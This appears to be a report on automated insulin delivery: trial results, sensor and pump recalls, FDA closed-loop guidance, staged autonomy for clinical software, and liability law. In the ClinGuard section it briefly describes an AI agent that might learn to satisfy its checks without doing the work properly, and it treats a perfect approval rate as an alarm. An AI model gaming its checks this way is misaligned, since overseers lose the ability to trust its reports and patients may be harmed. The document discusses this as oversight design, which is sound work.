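| MiniMed 670G/770G, 6 months | 252 people aged 2 to 80, type 1 | Injections, with or without a sensor | HbA1c 0.7 points lower if it began above 8%, otherwise 4.8 points less time below 70 |
| CIRCUIT | Pregnant women, type 1 | Usual insulin and a sensor | 12.6 points more time at 63–140 mg/dL |
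| 2IQP | More than 300 adults, type 2 | Existing insulin and a sensor | HbA1c down 0.9 points versus 0.3 |
| twiist, 13 weeks | 307 adults, type 2 | None | Time in range up from 57% to 73% |

The strongest evidence comes from the trials in which both groups had a sensor, because any difference should then come from the automation. In the young children, automation added about three hours in range each day. Some of the benefit in the MiniMed trial may come from the sensor itself, since some people in the injection group didn't have one. Even so, spending 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL means about 70 fewer minutes a day, a large reduction for people who were prone to lows.

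The twiist trial is weaker evidence of benefit because it had no control group. Sequel reports that participants who started with the highest HbA1c improved the most, but some of them would probably have improved anyway, because unusually high results tend to be followed by more typical ones.

*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomized trials with 786 people and found 22 percentage points more time in range with automated delivery. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such studies in type 2 diabetes are few and often small.

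Severe lows are the main danger of giving software control of insulin, but they were too rare in these trials to show much about the risk. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents* describes a trial of the iLet pump in which 3 of 112 young people using it had a severe low, compared with 1 of 53 receiving standard care. In another trial, neither group had any, and the twiist trial also recorded none. The MiniMed trial recorded 1.82 severe lows per 100 patient-years with automation, or about one episode in the whole group.

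These numbers are reassuring, but they can't rule out a modest increase or show a decrease. If 2 percent of people have a severe low during a trial, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of that rate.

### Trials without announced meals

Several recent trials let the software handle meals too. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes Pancreas4ALL, in which 16 adolescents at a residential camp used an open-source dosing app for three periods of three days. They counted carbohydrates in one period, gave a rough description of each meal in another, and announced nothing in the third. Average time in range was between 80 and 83 percent in all three. That is an excellent result, but three days at a camp don't show how well the app would work over a year at school.

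Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses the first human trial of MiniMed's Vivera algorithm. In the trial, 24 adults with type 1 diabetes went through three consecutive three-week phases, with and without meal announcements. Early data suggest that Vivera may keep glucose on target even when meals are not announced.

Fully closed-loop dosing may be easier in type 2 diabetes, because many patients still make some insulin, which reduces the effect of a late or missing dose. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports a trial in 26 adults on dialysis, who spent 20 days on a fully closed loop and 20 days on their usual insulin. Time in range was 53 percent on the loop and 38 percent on usual insulin. One person had severe low blood sugar during the closed-loop period, but the algorithm wasn't running at the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the loop's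 benefit, because participants on usual insulin wore a sensor whose readings they couldn't see.

Two larger randomized trials should give better answers. According to its protocol, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*, COYOTE is designed to follow 244 adults with type 2 diabetes for 26 weeks, with a working sensor in both groups. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod pumps, has begun enrolling up to 350 adults in EVOLVE. Its new system needs neither meal announcements nor start-up settings, and the company hopes to sell it from 2028.

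### Why the direction of a sensor error matters

A closed loop brings the sensor's reading to the target, but the wearer's true glucose can differ from that reading. Suppose the programmed basal rate is right but the sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high. The simplified controller adds insulin until the reading settles at 110 mg/dL. The true glucose is then 70, but an alarm set at 70 does not sound because the sensor still reads 110.

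If the sensor reads 40 too low, the controller withholds insulin until the true glucose settles at 150, which is still in range. In general, the true glucose ends up at the target minus the error. An error of the same size is much more dangerous when the reading is too high, because the target is closer to a harmful low than to a harmful high.

A person who doses from a faulty sensor might take a few wrong doses a day, and may notice feeling shaky before the next one. Software can repeat the error with every new reading and can't detect that symptom. For this reason, the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) warns that a sensor accurate enough to use on its own may not be accurate enough for a closed loop.

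Glucose sensors have given both falsely high and falsely low readings. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* covers three lots of FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that Abbott recalled in July 2024 because some gave falsely high readings. FDA listed seizures, coma and death among the possible consequences, and knew of two injuries.

Abbott's 2025 recall covered glucose sensors that read falsely low and were associated with hundreds of serious injuries, which shows that falsely low readings can also be dangerous. If a sensor reads 70 mg/dL while the true glucose is 300, a closed-loop system stops delivering insulin. Someone with type 1 diabetes could then develop *ketoacidosis*, a life-threatening buildup of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The injury count doesn't show that falsely low readings are more dangerous than falsely high ones, because it also depends on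 how many sensors were faulty and how long people wore them.

The harms FDA describes in the 2025 notice come from human decisions. However, the notice also includes instructions for people who used the sensors with a connected insulin delivery device, so faulty readings may have reached automated systems. FDA doesn't report how many injuries involved such a system.

### Blocked tubing, silent alarms and lost connections

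The pump, the phone and the connections between them can fail even when the sensor reads correctly. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) covers a November 2026 recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that falsely detect blockages. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* concerns torn tubing inside Omnipod 5 pods, and FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* concerns faulty speaker wiring in Tandem's t:slim X2. HCAM's *FDA Alert* gives the number of injuries linked to the speaker fault. FDA also published a notice about a phone app that works with the t:slim X2.

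| Fault | What happened | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| False blockage alarm, Tandem Mobi | Insulin stopped until the user responded | 1,248 (serious), by October 28, 2026 |
| Torn tubing, Omnipod 5 | Insulin leaked inside the pod, sometimes without an alarm | 476 (serious), by April 17, 2026 |
| Crashing phone app, t:slim X2 | Repeated restarts drained the pump's battery | 224, by April 15, 2024 |
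| Speaker wiring, t:slim X2 | A malfunction stopped insulin and glucose reporting | 59 |

The four faults caused roughly 2,000 injuries but no reported deaths. In all four cases the wearer received too little insulin, although people worry most about software giving an overdose. The counts don't give a risk per user, and there have been other recalls.

The largest potential change in glucose came from a safety feature that stops the insulin pump and sounds an alarm when it detects blocked tubing. This is sensible if the tubing is blocked. But if the alarm is false and the user sleeps through it for five hours, a pump set to 1 unit an hour withholds 5 units. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, that could raise glucose by 250 mg/dL. A blockage detector therefore needs a low false positive rate as much as a heart monitor does.

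The torn tubing is harder for software to handle because the pump counts the leaked insulin as delivered. A controller that treats 2 leaked units as insulin on board will hold back further insulin just when the wearer needs it. One clue to the leak is that the wearer's glucose keeps rising despite larger doses. The FDA notes that this could set off the Omnipod's "Automated Delivery Restriction" alert, which tells the user to look for a problem, but it warns affected users not to rely on alarms alone.

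A second type of alarm can help when a speaker fails, and Tandem planned vibration alerts for the t:slim X2. But any added part can fail too. According to another FDA notice, some software versions on the Tandem Mobi, which already vibrates, could wrongly detect a failure of the vibration motor. Users who got this alarm had to switch to their backup method of insulin delivery.

FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a software error that could make Control-IQ+ give too much or too little insulin. When the software filled a gap in sensor data, it misread the trend if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. Tandem told users to turn off the automation and let the pump run on its programmed rates. Only 85 Mobi pumps were affected. A separate defect, with one type of sensor, could cause an unexpected automatic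 correction dose. RegDataLab (2025) lists 122,958 units in the recall for that defect.

Software with no defect can still give the wrong dose if its settings are wrong. Suppose the wearer's clinician enters S as 50 mg/dL per unit, but one unit actually lowers this person's glucose by 70. At a glucose of 210, the software calculates that 2 units will lower it to 110, but they lower it to 70. A loop can partly compensate by cutting basal insulin as glucose falls. Insulet's plan to remove start-up settings would prevent this mistake, but the algorithm would then have to estimate each patient's needs correctly from the start.

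Cyberattacks are a smaller worry so far. FDA's closed-loop guidance lists them among the hazards manufacturers must analyze, since these pumps accept commands from other devices. In 2019, FDA warned that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to certain older Medtronic pumps and change their settings, though it knew of no patient harmed this way. A dose limit inside the pump offers some protection because it applies to any command, including an attacker's, unless the attacker can change the limit.

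### FDA's guidance and IEC 60601-1-10

FDA's 2023 guidance covers devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust a treatment in response. Each has a sensor, a control algorithm and an *actuator*, the part that delivers the treatment. The guidance, which isn't binding, recommends that manufacturers follow IEC 60601-1-10, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for developing such controllers. The clause numbers below are from the standard's 2020 edition.

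| Topic | Source | What it means for an insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Response | IEC clause 8.2.2.6 | How quickly glucose returns to target after a high, and how far it overshoots |
| Disturbances | IEC clause 8.2.3.2 | Tests with meals, exercise, illness and poor sensor signals |
| Dose limits | FDA guidance | Limits on the rate, the total over time (including insulin on board) and how fast the rate changes |
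| Fallback | IEC clause 8.2.2.3 | A defined safer mode for a lost sensor or a failed pump |
| Alarms | IEC clause 6.2 | A warning that reaches the wearer when a hazard exists |
| Logging | IEC clause 6.3 | A record of readings, doses and mode changes for investigating a failure |

FDA also asks manufacturers to test the device under the worst conditions they can reasonably foresee, with all combinations of adjustable settings. They can do much of this on simulated patients, which is safer than giving volunteers the wrong settings. But the guidance makes no specific recommendations for clinical studies, and its advice on machine learning is brief. FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model and show that the training and test data represent the intended patients. This matters for newer products. Insulet, for example, trained its algorithm on real and simulated patient data.

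The FDA is concerned that a good controller can hide a patient's deterioration. Suppose an infection makes the body resist insulin. The pump might keep glucose near 110 mg/dL by delivering 50 percent more insulin than usual, so no glucose alarm sounds and the wearer sees a normal number. The guidance therefore recommends showing how much treatment the device has delivered and warning the user if delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected.

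Fallback is the hardest part to get right, as the example night shows. If the sensor connection had failed just after 2:45, the simplified controller would have returned to its programmed rate of 1 unit an hour at 3:05, with glucose in the low 80s and still falling. That rate, though right for most nights, would have been wrong for this one. Keeping the insulin off indefinitely would be worse, because it could cause ketoacidosis. A better design might sound an alarm at once and keep the insulin off for another half hour before returning to the programmed rate.

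FDA wants designers to consider how long the user takes to react and whether they know what to do. If the user injected 3 units with a syringe while the pump was in manual mode, the software has no record of them and could give the same correction again when it returns to automated mode. The guidance therefore recommends that the device prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave before automation resumes.

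### What else could run in a closed loop?

Insulin dosing suits automation partly because a small sensor can measure glucose all day. A new reading arrives every few minutes, so the software can correct many of its own mistakes before they become serious. Doses can be small and have clear upper limits. The main drawback is that insulin acts slowly.

It also helps that patients and parents were already adjusting insulin several times a day. Without the software, they would usually be asleep at 3 a.m. and make no adjustment. If the software gives too much insulin, someone who notices in time can treat the resulting low blood glucose with sugar.

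FDA's guidance gives other examples of closed-loop treatment, including anesthesia, oxygen, blood pressure drugs and temperature control. Anesthesia and intravenous blood pressure drugs act faster than insulin, so software can see the effect of a dose sooner. But they have to be given in a hospital, where an anesthesiologist or intensive-care team is already present to take over. Blood pressure tablets are easier to take at home but act over hours to weeks, much too slowly for software to adjust the dose after each reading.

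Oxygen is probably the best candidate for wearable use. A clip on the finger measures saturation continuously, the body responds within minutes, and a device can be set never to deliver less than the 21 percent oxygen in ordinary air. But saturation doesn't capture every harm. In some people with chronic lung disease, extra oxygen causes carbon dioxide to build up in the blood while saturation looks fine. A controller could also mask a worsening pneumonia by raising the oxygen to compensate. It would therefore need a second measurement or a firm limit at which it alerts a clinician.

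Anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation meet none of these criteria, even though a watch can monitor heart rhythm all day. No wearable sensor measures whether the dose is right, and the first sign of a wrong dose may be a stroke or a serious bleed months later.

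## Deciding when to grant or withdraw autonomy

Insulin pumps gained authority in steps, starting with software that could only suspend delivery. Outside insulin delivery, developers have few examples to follow. Ragusa and colleagues found systems that prepared or took action, but none had reached sustained use. A hospital or manufacturer that wants software to act alone therefore needs its own procedure, with conditions for raising and lowering the software's autonomy level.

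### Four stages

Suppose a diabetes clinic has software that can cut a patient's overnight insulin by up to 10 percent after repeated lows at night. The clinic wants the software to eventually make these cuts without approval.

| Stage | What the software does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records the cuts it would make, while usual care continues | The live data arrive reliably, and independent reviewers find no more harmful decisions than in usual care |
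| Supervised pilot | Proposes each cut to a clinician, who approves or rejects it | Few proposals are harmful before correction, clinicians catch most of those, and they reply in time |
| Limited independent action | Makes small cuts for selected patients while trained staff are on duty | The rate of harmful cuts is below a limit set in advance, and patients do at least as well as with usual care, ideally in a randomized trial |
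| Wider use | Acts for more patients and at more sites | Each new site or patient group passes the earlier stages, and monitoring continues |

Silent running, also called shadow mode, tests the software on live data, including late and missing readings, without exposing anyone to its mistakes. But it can't show the effect of a dose change that nobody made. If the software would have cut an insulin dose, but the clinician left it unchanged and the patient's blood glucose fell too low that night, the cut would probably have helped. If the clinician made the same cut, the record shows only that the two agreed.

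Comparing software with usual care is important because clinicians make mistakes too. Festor and colleagues use standard care without AI as the baseline for both performance and safety. By this standard, software doesn't have to be perfect, but high accuracy isn't enough if clinicians already do better.

Bitterman and colleagues argue that developers should test whether an algorithm is safe as an assistive tool before they evaluate it as an autonomous one. Many algorithms are hard to inspect and may work poorly in a new population. The first pilots therefore need clinicians as backup, and data scientists who understand the software's limits, to catch errors before they cause harm.

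However, such a pilot measures how the clinician and the software perform together. If 20 of 1,000 proposed cuts would cause harm and clinicians stop 18 of them, only 2 reach patients, but all 20 would have if the software had acted alone. The clinic should therefore judge each proposal as the software wrote it, and have independent reviewers check a random sample of the approved ones.

Some functions are hardly workable if a person must approve each action. Nobody could approve 288 changes in insulin a day, and a watch that waits for approval is useless to a person in cardiac arrest. Developers of these functions have to rely more on simulation, artificially induced events and running the software without acting on its output, which is a good reason to set tighter limits when the software first acts alone.

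The evidence required also depends on the level of autonomy. On Festor and colleagues' scale, a clinical team should be able to work without Level 1 software, so its failure should do little harm. At Level 3, developers have to show that the software detects when it needs human help and that any delay before a human responds is acceptable. The clinic therefore can't rely only on evidence from its supervised pilot.

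Festor and colleagues worked on a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, for software that recommends sepsis treatment. The software uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a strategy by seeking the largest long-term reward. Evidence for this kind of software is hard to collect. Doctors disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, so reviewers have no agreed correct answers to check the recommendations against. Learning by trial and error on patients would be unethical, and no simulator is realistic enough to replace them. A dose may also improve blood pressure at once, harm the kidneys days later and affect survival after weeks. Reviewing decisions one at a time would miss much of the delayed effect, so such a system needs a trial that measures patient outcomes.

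### How many clean actions are enough?

Suppose the software makes n independent cuts and none of them causes harm. If the true probability of harm is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

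p ≈ 3/n

After 300 cuts without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 percent. The clinic needs about 3,000 cuts without harm to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. If one cut causes harm, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cuts, and the clinic needs about 4,700 cuts to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

A fairly safe system can fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the maximum allowed, the chance of at least one harmful cut in 3,000 is 63 percent. The clinic should decide beforehand what it will do if a harmful cut occurs. Otherwise it may be tempted to explain the harm away or extend the test until the numbers look better.

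The count also assumes that reviewers notice every harmful cut. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. A rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too lenient. With 10,000 patients and one cut a month each, that rate would mean 120 harmful cuts a year. That number might be acceptable if the harm is one night of slightly high glucose, but not if it is a hospital admission.

Repeated cuts for the same patient provide less evidence than the same number of cuts spread across different patients, because one patient's cuts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 1 patient in 50 habitually sleeps on the sensor, causing false low readings that lead to harmful cuts. A test with 100 patients has a 13 percent chance of including no such patient. In that case, the clinic would learn nothing about the problem even if it recorded 300 harmless cuts per patient instead of 30.

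A standard formula gives a rough correction. If each patient contributes m actions, the effective number of independent actions is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike one patient's results are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different patients) to 1 (always the same). For 100 patients with 30 cuts each, n is 3,000. If ρ is 0.2, the effective number is about 440, and the upper bound is about 1 in 150 instead of 1 in 1,000. If ρ is 1, the effective number is 100, and the upper bound is 3 percent.

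The same problem arises when all the patients attend one hospital or use one model of sensor. An insulin pump makes 3,000 decisions in ten and a half days, but an error-free record for one wearer is almost no evidence about how it will perform for anyone else. The clinic would learn much more from one decision for each of 3,000 patients at several hospitals.

### Varying autonomy from case to case

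The clinic doesn't have to give every insulin cut the same level of autonomy. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, propose a framework for chronic diseases such as hypertension and diabetes that sends each proposed action down one of three routes:

- Automatic execution is for low-risk tasks such as scheduling a visit or sending a refill reminder. The software must be confident, and the patient must resemble those in its training data.
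- Clinician review with a default is for actions such as a standard increase in medication. The action goes ahead if the clinician doesn't reply within a set time.
- A mandatory decision is for new drugs, unusual patients and cases in which the software has low confidence. Nothing happens until a clinician has reviewed the case.

The framework checks for unusual patients separately from checking the software's confidence, because software can assign high confidence to a wrong result for a kind of patient unlike those in its data. It also enforces rules on consent and contact times outside the learned part of the system, so the algorithm can't override them to get a better predicted result.

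Letting a proposed drug increase take effect when no clinician responds is much harder to defend, because it treats silence as approval even without a standing order. If a clinic receives 200 such proposals a week and leaves 10 percent unanswered, 20 patients get an increase that nobody considered. That number would probably be higher in the busiest weeks.

Singh and colleagues tested the learned treatment strategies on synthetic patients but did not test the routing. In simulated type 2 diabetes, the best strategy brought 42 percent of patients under control, compared with 27 percent for the simulated clinicians. This strategy gave extra weight to the decisions of more effective clinicians. Singh and colleagues consider this weighting the key innovation, but the strategy also used a different reward from the one their framework proposes. With the proposed reward, the weighting raised control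 only from 16 to 17 percent, well below the rate for the simulated clinicians.

Testing the routing would require real clinicians, or a realistic model of how they respond. Singh and colleagues estimate that at least 70 percent of routine scheduling and outreach will run automatically. They leave open when the software can safely move a type of decision from mandatory review to automatic execution.

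A clinic could collect some of the missing evidence during silent running by recording the route each case would have taken. Only cases that would have been executed automatically would count toward the 3,000. If 30 percent of cases qualify, the clinic would need about 10,000 cases in total.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) instead varies autonomy by the type of work. The paper's system supervises an AI agent that coordinates hospital paperwork, such as placing a patient in a nursing facility. At Level 0 the agent drafts silently, at Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 2 the agent may carry out certain low-risk administrative actions alone. Each grant of autonomy covers one task, one version of the pathway (the written steps for that task) and one hospital unit. Permission to send referrals from one ward therefore doesn't extend to another ward, or to the same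 ward after somebody revises the pathway.

A separate layer of fixed rules checks every action before it takes effect, and high-risk clinical orders stay as drafts until a clinician signs them. A "circuit breaker" automatically lowers the agent's autonomy level after near misses, slow responses, worse results in some patient groups or an unusual pattern of agreement. An approval rate of 100 percent can trigger an alarm, because it may mean the agent has learned to satisfy the checks without doing the work properly.

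Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard's checks by inserting faults, such as an invented policy or a task marked complete when it was only partly done. The checks caught 91 percent of 1,000 faults in synthetic records and 87 percent of 500 faults in records from real patients. The team derived these faults from the system's own rules, however, and natural errors may be harder to catch. No action in the tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required documents, so the tests do not show whether ClinGuard lets good actions through.

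The circuit breaker has not yet operated in live care. Duke University plans a trial in which hospital units switch from usual care to ClinGuard at randomly chosen times. Each unit would begin at Level 0, then move to Level 1, so the trial wouldn't test independent action. Three members of the team have a pending patent application on the methods.

### Drift and patient groups

Software that was safe last year can become unsafe without any change to its code because of *drift*, a change over time in the data or in what the data mean for patients. For example, a new batch of sensors may read slightly low, or the clinic may start treating older patients.

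ClinGuard's design detects drift with a *cumulative sum*, which adds up small departures from a baseline so that a lasting change stands out from one bad week. Suppose the clinic tests a random sample of its low-glucose detections each week and normally finds that 10 percent are false. It ignores the first 2 points above that baseline and adds the rest to a running total, which can't fall below zero:

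new total = max(0, old total + this week's percentage − 12)

The clinic sets the alarm at 10.

| Week | False detections | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0 |
| 2 | 16% | 4 |
| 3 | 9% | 1 |
| 4 | 15% | 4 |
| 5 | 17% | 9 |
| 6 | 16% | 13 |

The bad result in week 2 doesn't raise the alarm, but three bad results in a row do. The clinic has to set a new baseline whenever the software or the pathway changes. It should also monitor the inputs, such as average glucose and the share of missing readings, because these can reveal a faulty sensor before anyone confirms a false detection.

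Drift is harder to see once the software acts alone. If it cuts insulin and the patient has no low blood sugar that night, the cut may have worked or may have been unnecessary. The clinic can keep sending a small random share of cases to a clinician who decides without seeing the software's proposal. This takes some extra work, but it lets the clinic keep comparing the software's decisions with a clinician's.

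An average can also hide harm to a small group. If 150 of the clinic's 3,000 clean cuts were for patients over 80, the upper bound for that group is 3/150, or 2 percent, which is 20 times the limit of 1 in 1,000. The clinic should keep requiring approval for these patients until it has enough evidence from this group.

Checking many groups creates false alarms, though. With 20 independent groups and a 5 percent false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. The clinic can respond to an alarm by requiring approval again for the affected group while it investigates, instead of shutting everything down. Even so, patients in that group may wait longer for a change they need.

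Matching usual care is also not always the right goal. Singh and colleagues point out that clinicians may intensify treatment less for patients with unstable housing or money problems, and software that learns from their decisions would do the same. Singh and colleagues leave each organization to decide whether to correct for this.

### Changing the software

A manufacturer may update a model to fix drift, but the update can weaken the evidence that justified autonomy. FDA's *predetermined change control plan* addresses part of this problem. According to Wu and colleagues, the manufacturer has to list the permitted changes to the model and its data before the product ships. The manufacturer generally doesn't need a new submission for a change within the authorized plan.

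For the insulin software, a plan might allow retraining on new data from the same sensors if accuracy stays above a stated minimum. Raising the largest cut from 10 to 30 percent, or adding children, would need new evidence because the original evidence covers neither. Removing the clinician's approval would also need new evidence, even if the algorithm stayed the same.

Before any update, the clinic or manufacturer can replay stored cases through the old and new versions. Wu and colleagues want testers to check both the actions that only the new version allows and those that only it blocks. An update that prevents five harmful cuts might also block 50 useful ones. If the two versions differ on many cases, the old count of clean cuts no longer applies, and the software should return to silent running. Each action's record should include the software version, so that investigators can tell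 which version caused a problem.

### Keeping people able to take over

Autonomy can weaken the skills of the clinicians who serve as backup. A clinician who once adjusted 20 insulin doses a week might now adjust only two a month, and these would be the hardest cases because the software handles the rest. Bitterman and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose skills through lack of practice and reduced attention, and suggest simulating system failures as training.

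The blind review of randomly chosen cases also helps, because it gives clinicians regular practice on ordinary patients. The clinic should also run unannounced drills and measure how long staff take to notice a failure, find the patient's current dose and make a safe decision. If they take two hours when the patient could be in danger after one, they are too slow to be a reliable backup, and the software should have less autonomy.

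### When to take autonomy away

The clinic should write its withdrawal triggers before the software first acts alone, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it.

| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| A serious injury that an automatic cut may have caused | Stop all automatic cuts until an investigation ends |
| A drift alarm | Require approval for every cut |
| Worse results in one patient group | Require approval for that group |
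| A sensor recall or an unplanned update | Return to silent running for the affected devices |
| No trained person on duty, or a failed drill | Make no new automatic cuts until backup is available |

Software can lower its own autonomy level automatically, but people should decide when to raise it again, because a false alarm creates some extra work, while a mistaken return to autonomy could harm a patient. In ClinGuard's design, a problem with a single action, such as a missing acknowledgment, can stop that action while it is under way. Drift or a gap between patient groups can only lower the level for later actions, because detecting these problems takes many cases.

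Withdrawing autonomy also has risks. Stopping the insulin software doesn't restore the doses it has already cut, so somebody has to review them. If 500 patients each generate one proposal a week, requiring approval again adds 100 decisions per working day, and the clinic needs staff ready to make them. ClinGuard authorizes no changes if it can't verify its rules or write to its log. This fallback is cautious, but as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, it makes the work depend on the supervising software staying available.

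### ADVOCATE, a planned AI agent for heart disease

The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is trying to take a much more ambitious system through similar stages in 39 months. Its ADVOCATE program aims to build an AI agent that would manage heart disease between clinic visits. The program's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), covers people with heart failure or a previous heart attack, while *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gives the target population as people with heart failure.

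A clinician would prescribe the agent, and the patient would reach it by app, web, phone or text. It would combine health records with data from wearables and home devices, including heart rate, ECGs, blood pressure, glucose, activity and weight. Each pattern it looks for would still need its own validation. ARPA-H wants the agent to manage prescription orders and change existing prescriptions autonomously for heart failure, atrial fibrillation, hypertension and high cholesterol. The health system using the agent would set its limits and require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations.

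A second AI agent would supervise the first. It would assess the risk of acting and of not acting, let safe actions proceed and send others to a clinician. If the first agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisor could force a hard stop and switch it to a safe mode. ARPA-H wants developers to build and train the two agents independently of each other, partly so that the supervisor doesn't just agree with the agent it checks. The goal is to stop requiring clinicians to approve every output, and the FAQ page states that "more automation is preferred".

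The case for this much autonomy is that usual care for heart failure is often poor. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) reports that only about 1 percent of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three of the four main drug classes. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. But Rahul Deo, a co-founder of Atman Health, one of the companies building the agent, warns that a single wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm.

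ADVOCATE's safety targets look weak next to that risk. The agent's serious error rate must be below 5 percent in the first phase, which uses synthetic patients, and below 3 percent in the second, which compares it with cardiologists. If the rate is per case, 100 independent cases without a serious error would be enough to show that it is below 3 percent. Both limits are far above 1 in 1,000, although they are for continuing development, not public release, and the agent must also perform no worse than cardiologists.

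The supervisor could close much of the gap. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 medication decisions, 300 of them serious errors, and the supervisor correctly classifies 95 percent of both good and bad decisions, its target accuracy. It would stop 285 of the errors and miss 15. It would also stop 485 correct decisions, leaving clinicians with 770 to review. But this assumes that the two agents fail independently. If a faulty scale reports the wrong weight, both may use it, and the supervisor would miss many more errors.

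In September 2026, ARPA-H named the teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will build competing versions of the heart agent, and Stanford University will build the supervisor. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in their health systems, and a Johns Hopkins laboratory will evaluate them independently. Atman uses a language model to talk to patients and read records, but it makes clinical decisions with a fixed set of rules, so those decisions should be easier to audit and to replay after an update. Tempus plans to continuously track health records and readings from home heart-rate monitors.

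The plans include several of the stages described above. Atman intends to run a silent study at one center, and Kaiser plans silent running followed by randomized trials. ARPA-H wants the final trials to compare the agent with usual care on hospital admissions, emergency visits, deaths from heart disease and serious adverse events. These are the right outcomes, but the trials fall in the last 15 months of the program, and the teams have to apply to FDA within the first 24 months. FDA may therefore have to judge an application before the best evidence is available. ARPA-H also wants the agents to accept remote updates during the trials, so it could be unclear which version the results describe.

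This ARPA-H funding pays for development but doesn't authorize anyone to sell the agent or use it in routine care. FDA decides separately whether a finished product is safe and effective enough for a stated use. The program's manager, Haider Warraich, has said that FDA can't authorize "an AI doctor" but can authorize a technology that improves outcomes in heart failure, according to BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI* (2026). FDA could reject an application, ask for more evidence or authorize a version that only makes recommendations. As of November 10, 2026, Atman Health was still preparing its system for FDA's review (Atman Health, 2026).

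## Who is liable when a patient is harmed

FDA authorization lets a company sell a device, but it doesn't determine who pays if the device injures someone. In the United States, courts decide that mostly under state law, and an injured patient has four main kinds of claim.

In a *malpractice* claim, the patient has to show that a clinician's care fell below what a competent professional in the same field would have provided, and that this caused the injury.

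A *product liability* claim is against the company that made or sold a product. The patient has to show that a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings caused the injury. Under *strict liability*, the company can lose even if it was careful, but states differ on when this applies.

An *institutional negligence* claim concerns the hospital's own failures, such as leaving an alert dashboard unstaffed. Hospitals are usually also liable for malpractice by their employees.

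*Contract* claims rest on promises, mostly between businesses. For example, a supplier may give a hospital an *indemnity*, a promise to cover certain losses. This affects who ultimately pays, but it doesn't usually stop a patient who never signed the contract from suing.

Few rulings apply these claims to medical software. Mello and Guha (*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, some outside medicine. Patients struggled because they had to show how and why the software failed, not just that it gave a wrong result. The courts did not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so rulings on older programs may also shape AI cases. According to the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), no case directly addresses how AI changes the standard of care.

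Richard Anderson, who heads a malpractice insurer, says in Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026) that courts have long experience with lawsuits against doctors and hospitals but hardly any precedent for holding an AI system liable for harm. Patients' lawyers may therefore sue the clinician first, even when the error came from the software.

### When federal law blocks a claim

Device manufacturers have a defense that clinicians lack, called *preemption*. Federal law overrides a state safety requirement that is "different from, or in addition to" FDA's requirements for a device. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that these state requirements can include the duties a patient relies on in an injury claim. A court asks whether FDA has set specific requirements for the device and, if so, whether the patient's claim would hold the manufacturer to different or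 additional ones.

Devices in the highest US risk class (Class III) generally meet the first test because FDA approves their design and labeling in detail. A patient can still sue if the company broke a federal requirement that matches a duty under state law. Lawyers call this kind of suit a *parallel claim*.

Two lawsuits over the LifeVest, a wearable defibrillator, show that such claims can survive attempts to dismiss them. In the first, summarized in Midpage's *Dennis Godelia v. Zoll Services*, Debra Godelia's vest sounded an alarm in 2013 but didn't deliver a shock, and she died two days later. Her family said Zoll's staff had told her it would always shock when needed. The FDA later sent Zoll a warning letter about violations of its manufacturing rules. A trial court dismissed the case, but the Eleventh Circuit's *Godelia v. ZOLL Services, LLC* (2018) revived every claim except one for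 emotional distress. In the second, a Tennessee court refused to dismiss a widow's claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zoll Medical Fails to Exit Wearable Defibrillator Death Suit* (2020). These rulings let the families continue their lawsuits but did not find that the vests were defective.

The law is less settled for the middle risk class (Class II), which includes many glucose sensors. Tauber (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend manufacturers, says that most lower courts had long refused preemption for devices without premarket approval. But in 2024, two federal trial courts held that preemption blocked claims over Dexcom's G6 glucose sensor. Both courts found that FDA's "special controls" for this type of sensor, which cover its testing, performance and labeling, were specific enough to preempt the claims.

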